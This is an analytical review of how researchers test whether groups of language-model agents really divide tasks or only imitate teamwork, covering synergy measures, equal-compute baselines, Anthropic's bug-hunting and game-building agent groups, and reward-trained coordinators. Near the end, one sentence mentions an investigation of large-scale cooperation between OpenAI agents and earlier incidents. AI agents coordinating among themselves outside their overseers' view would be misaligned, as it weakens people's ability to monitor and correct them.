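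**S = I(error now; error next) − Σ I(guess of agent k now; error next)**

The sum covers all ten agents. In an invented example, the current error carries 0.6 bits about the next error and each guess carries 0.02 bits, so S is 0.6 − (10 × 0.02) = 0.4. If each guess carried 0.1 bits, S would be −0.4. Information shared by several agents is subtracted once for each of them, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

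### Randomised baselines

Estimates from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle exchanged guesses among agents within a round, which kept the group's total the same but removed any lasting difference between agents. Another disrupted the order of the guesses. Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that only performed binary search, without coordinating. These agents usually swung between too high and too low, and succeeded only if the target was divisible by the group size.

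Riedl describes the time shuffle differently in the main text and the appendix, and the difference matters. In the main text, the shuffle preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. In the appendix, it reorders short blocks of rounds for all the agents at once, which disrupts each agent's own pattern too.

This matters because the synergy measure can be positive when agents only follow their own habits and don't interact. Suppose two agents independently repeat their own random bits, and the target of the prediction is the pair of next bits. Each agent carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2. Intuitively, each bit is unique information. However, the redundancy measure Riedl used for the main results counts the two contributions as redundant because they are equal in size, even though they are about different bits. It therefore gives 1 bit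 of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Comparing against a baseline that preserves individual habits would cancel this spurious synergy, because the baseline would have the same amount, but a baseline that destroys those habits would leave some of it in the result.

The results for pairs depend heavily on the method used to remove individual patterns. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, two such methods gave opposite results. The table shows the p-values for synergy above the baseline, with values below 0.05 counted as significant.

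| Correction | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent's linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Remove the pattern of simulated binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the binary-search correction stricter and attributes the third prompt's failure under the other correction to sparse data. That is plausible, because the prompts recommended binary search, which a straight line describes poorly. But if the stricter correction is right, the apparent synergy under the other two prompts came from agents separately following the same advice. The evidence for synergy between pairs under the third prompt then depends on a p-value of 0.025 in one of several analyses.

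The test of the group's error was positive under all three prompts, most clearly under the plain one. This result is also less secure than it looks, because its overall significance comes from combining many groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance.

### Synergy and success

The third prompt had a clearer effect on alignment. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only under this prompt. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, and Riedl interprets the pattern as agents converging on a shared response to the group's feedback. The agents also differed more consistently from one another than under the plain prompt. Because groups received their prompts at random, these results are good evidence that the prompts changed the agents'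 behaviour.

The success rates of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between prompts, and neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups with high synergy and high redundancy did somewhat better (p = 0.014). Evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

Qwen3, a reasoning model, succeeded in 51 per cent of games with the plain prompt, 71 per cent with personas and 58 per cent when it was also told to think about others. With 100 groups per prompt, the drop from 71 to 58 per cent is statistically borderline, but there is no sign that thinking about others helped. Some Qwen3 agents wrote at length about what the other agents might be doing and could not settle on a number, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

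The shuffles also cannot show whether coordination caused success, because Riedl rearranged guesses after the games had ended and so did not change the feedback agents received during play. An experimenter could replay feedback from another group with the same target and see whether success falls. However, even agents that only perform binary search need accurate feedback, so a fall would show that feedback matters but would not prove that the agents had specialised.

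### The case for information decomposition

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that their claims can't be compared or disputed. They propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This criterion would exclude a group whose members merely agree, however impressive their messages, and other researchers could check the result against a baseline.

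Studies that share this vocabulary can still measure different amounts of synergy, because researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of redundancy. Suppose that two agents each produce a fair bit, and the outcome is 1 only if both bits are 1. Together the bits carry 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone carries 0.31. If redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, it is 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas count as synergy only what can be disclosed about the outcome without revealing anything about either bit, and they obtain 0.31 bits for the same case.

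The result also depends on what the researcher treats as the parts, the outcome and the time step. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so studies of larger groups examine pairs or triplets and can miss patterns that involve more agents. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking any method on simple cases with known answers. These include the exclusive-or and a case that tests whether a measure counts unique information as redundant, as happens with the two agents that repeat their own bits.

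They also warn that complex behaviour may have a simpler mechanism. The ten guessing agents all respond to the same feedback, which could make their guesses jointly informative even if no agent takes account of the others. To establish a mechanism, researchers would have to intervene, for example by altering what one agent receives and measuring how the others change.

### Synergy, origin and usefulness

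Synergy is evidence of statistical dependence between agents, but not of its source. Two agents might work out during a game that one should guess high and the other low, or both might recall this arrangement from an account of the game. Their guesses, and therefore the synergy, could be identical in either case. Riedl cites a 2024 report of human groups whose members take on specialised roles in this guessing game, and a recent model may have been trained on it. None of the shuffles would detect recall, because they alter the recorded guesses and not the agents' training.

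Synergy also does not show that the dependence between agents serves the task. If two agents' bits jointly determine whether the group's next total is too high, there is synergy between them even if the group never reaches its target.

Agents can also divide a task perfectly without producing any synergy. In the earlier problem of counting a hexadecimal number's binary digits, one agent could report the binary length of the leading digit (1 to 4), another could report that of the remaining digits (a multiple of 4), and the answer would be their sum. Each possible answer corresponds to only one pair of reports, so each agent supplies a separate part of the information, and none of it depends on a joint pattern like exclusive-or. A test for synergy could therefore miss this division of labour, even though each agent has solved a subgoal and the answer requires both results.

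## Testing whether agents really divide a task

Agents can divide a task perfectly without producing synergy that a statistical test could detect, as the binary digits example showed, so researchers can also examine the work directly. Real division of a task has four observable signs: the agents' parts differ, each part suits the agent that gets it, the group combines the results, and the group does better than independent agents given the same computation.

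Team talk, such as role names, plans and thanks, can imitate each of these signs.

| Sign of division | How to test it | Team talk that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts differ | Measure how much the agents' work overlaps | Agents take different role names |
| Each part suits its agent | Swap parts between agents and see whether the results get worse | "You're our security expert, so take this one" |
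| The group combines the results | Change one agent's result and see whether the final answer changes to match | "Great work, I'll build on that" |
| The group beats independent agents | Give both the same amount of computation | A plan to get more done together |

Changing one agent's result tests a group in the same way that replacing a subgoal tests a single model. Swapping the agents' parts is informative only if the agents differ in training, tools or information, since identical copies can swap parts without performing worse. A group can also divide a task properly and still do worse than independent agents, because messages use up tokens. The comparison at equal computation therefore measures only whether dividing the task improves performance. The other tests are needed to establish whether the agents divided it.

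### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had identical prompts and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code.

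With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is 9.9 flaws per million tokens compared with 3.2, so coordination seems to have tripled the rate.

However, the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. The group found roughly 133 flaws in the core directories, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable when only these flaws are counted, and with only 21 flaws in one of the runs, chance could explain the remaining gap. Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find.

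This correction may understate the group's performance, because the 27 million tokens include those the group spent outside the core directories. If half were spent outside, the group's rate inside the core directories was also 9.9. A better control would let independent agents search anywhere with the same 27 million tokens. They might keep searching the same places, in which case coordination would have a clear benefit.

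The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so their parts probably did differ. It is not known whether the specialists were better at their own kind of flaw than other agents would have been. The agents also had little work to combine, since one agent missing a flaw did not spoil another's work. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the group missed only 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so combining the searches would have helped the independent agents much more than the group.

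### Building a game

Agents depend on one another more when they build something together. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for the web. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and a change became part of the game once someone merged it.

The experiment also measured code sharing. An agent's score was the average proportion of each file it worked on that other agents wrote, weighted by the agent's own contribution to each file. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

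| Model | Proposed changes merged | Shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | More sharing than with the other models that merged most of their changes |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, and most of these were still open at the end. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. This could be a sensible way to divide the work, since two programmers who each write a separate module would also score near zero for sharing. But it is only sensible if the modules work together, and all the games were poor. They ran at a speed unsuited to human players,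 and their interfaces were very hard to understand. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which would be a problem however well they divided the work. It is also unclear whether working in a group helped, because there were no games built by single agents for comparison.

The agents received one of three prompts. One told them to form teams and work together, another specified the teams (such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing), and the third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. This suggests that role names and a hierarchy don't by themselves lead agents to divide a task usefully, although a modest benefit would be hard to detect when the games were so poor.

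### Shared habits

In an early version of the game experiment, all 30 agents ran the same model and started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This didn't help the group, because separate branches need separate names. It looks like what isolated copies with a common habit would do. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together but each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have discussed their choices.

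Such habits make it harder for agents to divide a task, because agents that make the same choices tend to take on the same part. The habits could come from the pretraining corpus or from later training, and the matching names are not enough to tell which.

Anthropic also tested whether groups combine facts that their members hold separately. Four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined, should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In 400 discussions per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time with the other models. Four agents tossing coins would reach such a majority 31 per cent of the time, so most models did little better than chance,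 and some did worse.

The agents seem to share a habit of settling on what everyone already knows. Their settling on it is weaker evidence of habit than the branch names are, because the shared facts alone would lead every agent to the same wrong answer at first. Groups of people also fail this way.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran a similar test with four options and five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6 per cent of the problems. The groups chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing and 92.5 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. Replacing each message with text from a different problem raised the groups' accuracy to 24.8 per cent. The real messages mostly repeated the wrong answer. When an agent's four partners agreed with its wrong answer, it changed its mind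 4.4 per cent of the time after reading their real messages and 63.0 per cent of the time after reading the irrelevant ones.

### Giving both sides the same computation

Groups of agents usually use more computation than single agents, and this can improve accuracy even if their messages are useless. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, a system in which several agents look up information. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its developer's own evaluation, but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

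A fairer comparison gives the extra tokens to independent attempts by one agent and takes a vote among the answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many such attempts cost as much as one discussion:

**k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r**

K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. The fraction r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, and the prompt makes up the rest. The first term counts the answers, and the second counts the messages that agents read from one another after the first round. If five agents talk for three rounds and r is 0.5, k is 15 + 20 = 35. If the group were compared with only five independent attempts, it would have seven times as much computation as they do.

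In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, five agents debated 250 exam-style questions for three rounds. They answered 56.7 per cent correctly, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent attempts answered 58.1 per cent correctly, using 13,982 tokens per question. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so a large benefit from debate is unlikely.

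Replacing the messages with answers to other questions reduced the group's accuracy only slightly, to 55.0 per cent. This is close to a direct test of team talk, because the agents still appeared to be having a discussion, but its content was irrelevant.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little benefit here. If every agent has the same prompt, their messages contain no evidence about the answer that is not already in the prompt:

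**I(answer; messages | prompt) = 0**

Talking could still be useful, because a model with limited ability may not work out everything that follows from its prompt, and reading another attempt might help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats the comparison between debate and voting as a question for experiment. Exam questions also give five identical agents little to divide, so the result is stronger evidence about debate than about division of labour.

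Larger models have given similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three model families, including Gemini 2.5, on questions that require several linked steps. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, a single agent consistently matched or beat groups of agents. The paper argues that dividing a problem adds communication bottlenecks where agents can lose information.

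Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group of agents beat a single attempt, the group did not beat several independent attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion may not be typical. The equal-token comparisons also favour tasks that fit comfortably into one agent's context. Epoch AI points out that on longer tasks, spreading the same number of tokens over several agents can avoid the difficulty models have with very long contexts.

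### Learning to split from results

A model can learn to split tasks by copying given subgoals or by using feedback on how well another model solves the subgoals it proposes. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on tasks where a system must work out a program from example inputs and outputs.

In one example, a program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. One network, the splitter, proposes the intermediate list [7, −1, 2, −2, −1] as a subgoal. A second network, the solver, then has to find the operation that produces it.

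A splitter trained only to copy given subgoals proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers are right, so this counts as nearly correct in training. But the solver has no correct step to find, because no operation on single numbers can turn one 1 into 0 and the other 1 into −1.

Zenkner and colleagues first trained the solver and then froze it, so that it no longer changed. They rewarded the splitter for subgoals that made the correct next operation likely:

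**R(subgoal) = −CE[ solver(input, subgoal), correct operation ]**

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the solver gives the correct operation a high probability. In each training step, the splitter samples a subgoal, and training compares its reward with that of the subgoal the splitter would normally choose. If the sampled subgoal scores higher, training makes the splitter more likely to choose it. The splitter also keeps learning from the given subgoals.

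The table compares this splitter with one that only copied, both working with the same solver. Deepcoder and Lambdabeam are two sets of list problems.

| Measure (per cent) | Deepcoder, copying | Deepcoder, trained against the solver | Lambdabeam, copying | Lambdabeam, trained against the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that match the given ones | 79.2 | 31.7 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| Steps the solver gets right | 73.0 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
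| Whole tasks solved | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Tasks solved that need longer programs than those in training | 33.3 | 40.7 | 28.5 | 32.5 |

The splitter that agreed less with the given subgoals was more useful to the solver. An evaluator who judged a group's plan by its similarity to an expert's would have preferred the worse splitter. On a third set of problems, whose steps have a fixed order, the solver solved 94.1 per cent with either splitter. This suggests that the improvement on list problems came from better splits and not just from the additional training signal.

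The given subgoals were still better overall. When the solver received all of them, it solved 94.7 per cent of the Deepcoder tasks. However, the splitter trained against the solver solved about 63 of 2,000 tasks on which the given subgoals failed. Training also still required copying. Without it, the splitter produced degenerate subgoals and the system solved fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks.

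Evidence from a pretrained language model is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69 of 200 tasks after training against the solver, compared with 61 after the same amount of further copying. The first version solved 13 tasks that the second did not, and failed 5 that the second solved. These results come from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

The splitter and the solver exchange only lists of numbers, so they divide the task usefully without any conversation. To check whether the parts suit this particular solver, an experimenter could pair the same splitter with a solver trained differently. If they do, the advantage over copying should shrink.

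### Coordinators trained by reward

In August 2025, Epoch AI observed that developers often wrote the agents' roles into prompts. It predicted that models would instead learn to create and coordinate other agents. When a person writes the roles into the prompt, they have already done much of the work of dividing the task, so it is hard to credit the model with it.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the developer Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a coordinator trained by reward. It can create up to 100 subagents and give each a subtask. Only the coordinator learns, because the developers freeze the subagents. The reward has three parts:

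**reward = λ₁ · (subagents created) + λ₂ · (subtasks finished) + task performance**

The first part prevents "serial collapse", in which the coordinator does everything itself. The second discourages "spurious parallelism", in which the coordinator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The developers gradually reduce the weights of both parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that only performance on the task counts by the end of training.

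They also limit the number of critical steps, which are the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to assign a 60-step job to three subagents. The total is 21 critical steps if each subagent does 20 steps, 51 if one does 50 and the others do 5 each, and 61 if all three repeat the whole job. The limit therefore favours an even split over duplicated work, but it doesn't penalise a useless subagent that finishes before the slowest one.

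The training tasks were too large for one agent to finish easily within its limits, but the prompts did not include an instruction to work in parallel. On tasks that required collecting many pieces of information, the group scored 79.0 per cent on a measure of correctness and completeness, against 72.8 per cent for one agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the coordinator and every subagent could each take up to 100 steps in one such test, so the group could do far more work than one agent. These figures therefore do not show an advantage at equal computation.

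Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a model to act as both an organiser and its workers. The organiser can assign a question to a worker, continue its own reasoning and collect the result later. Chi and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples written by GPT-4o, because existing text collections rarely contain reasoning in this format. GPT-4o mostly used the same two patterns of assigning and collecting work, so the researchers added variety by prompting it with randomly chosen patterns. They then trained the model with rewards for correct answers and for having several workers active at once.

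A harder form of Countdown requires four different solutions to each puzzle. The model found all four in 89.0 per cent of the puzzles, while two baselines without an organiser managed 68.6 and 70.5 per cent. In the published example, the organiser asks a worker to look for solutions that use multiplication while it tries other combinations. It then uses the worker's result to check which solutions are still missing and assigns another search.

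The comparison with independent agents is less convincing. That baseline kept the four most common solutions from two attempts, although checking the arithmetic would have been a better way to choose. On mathematics problems, four independent attempts with a vote matched the organised group on one set, at 38.7 per cent, and scored 72.8 per cent against the group's 73.3 on another. But the group took 28 per cent less time. It probably also used less computation on the second set, since its workers' reported activity implies at most about 4,100 generated tokens per problem, compared with roughly 8,000 for four separate attempts.

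### Copied team dialogue in trained coordinators

In Chi and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's examples could assign work in the right format but solved none of the Countdown puzzles. The format alone therefore can't explain its later success.

The examples still mattered. When Chi and colleagues left them out and trained with rewards alone, accuracy on Countdown reached 64.8 per cent, and only one agent worked at a time. When they kept the examples but removed the reward for simultaneous work, the mathematics model also went back to using little more than one agent at a time, and its accuracy fell by only 2 points. On those problems, the model seems to have spread its work among several agents mainly because training rewarded it.

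The Countdown model also solved 89.4 per cent of small Sudoku puzzles without further training, compared with 84.2 per cent for independent attempts. It cannot have copied a way of splitting Sudoku from the Countdown examples, but it may have learned one from its pretraining data.

Kimi K2.5's results are unlikely to come from empty team talk, because its training does not reward a plan or a word of thanks by itself, and duplicated work does not reduce the number of critical steps. The subagents do not learn, so most of the improvement during training must come from the coordinator, although the developers replaced small subagents with larger ones partway through.

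Even after this training, the coordinator may still be copying when it plans and names the parts. Its pretraining corpus must contain many descriptions of people sharing out work, and a diagram in Kimi's announcement shows subagents called "AI Researcher", "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker". Reward training can make such names more common whether or not they help, as it can with a single model's phrases. Outsiders cannot easily test this by changing the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, notes that the public materials are not sufficient to reproduce the full recipe.

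The origin of cooperation is also hard to establish outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) documented large-scale cooperation between OpenAI agents in July 2026, but it did not cover earlier incidents from training, so it does not trace the cooperation to training.

Researchers could still test what the agents' dialogue contributes in a finished system. In one version, they could replace role names with numbers and delete plans and thanks, leaving only the subtasks and results. In another, they could keep all the dialogue but give several agents the same subtask. If the agents really divide the work, performance should drop only a little in the first version and much more in the second.
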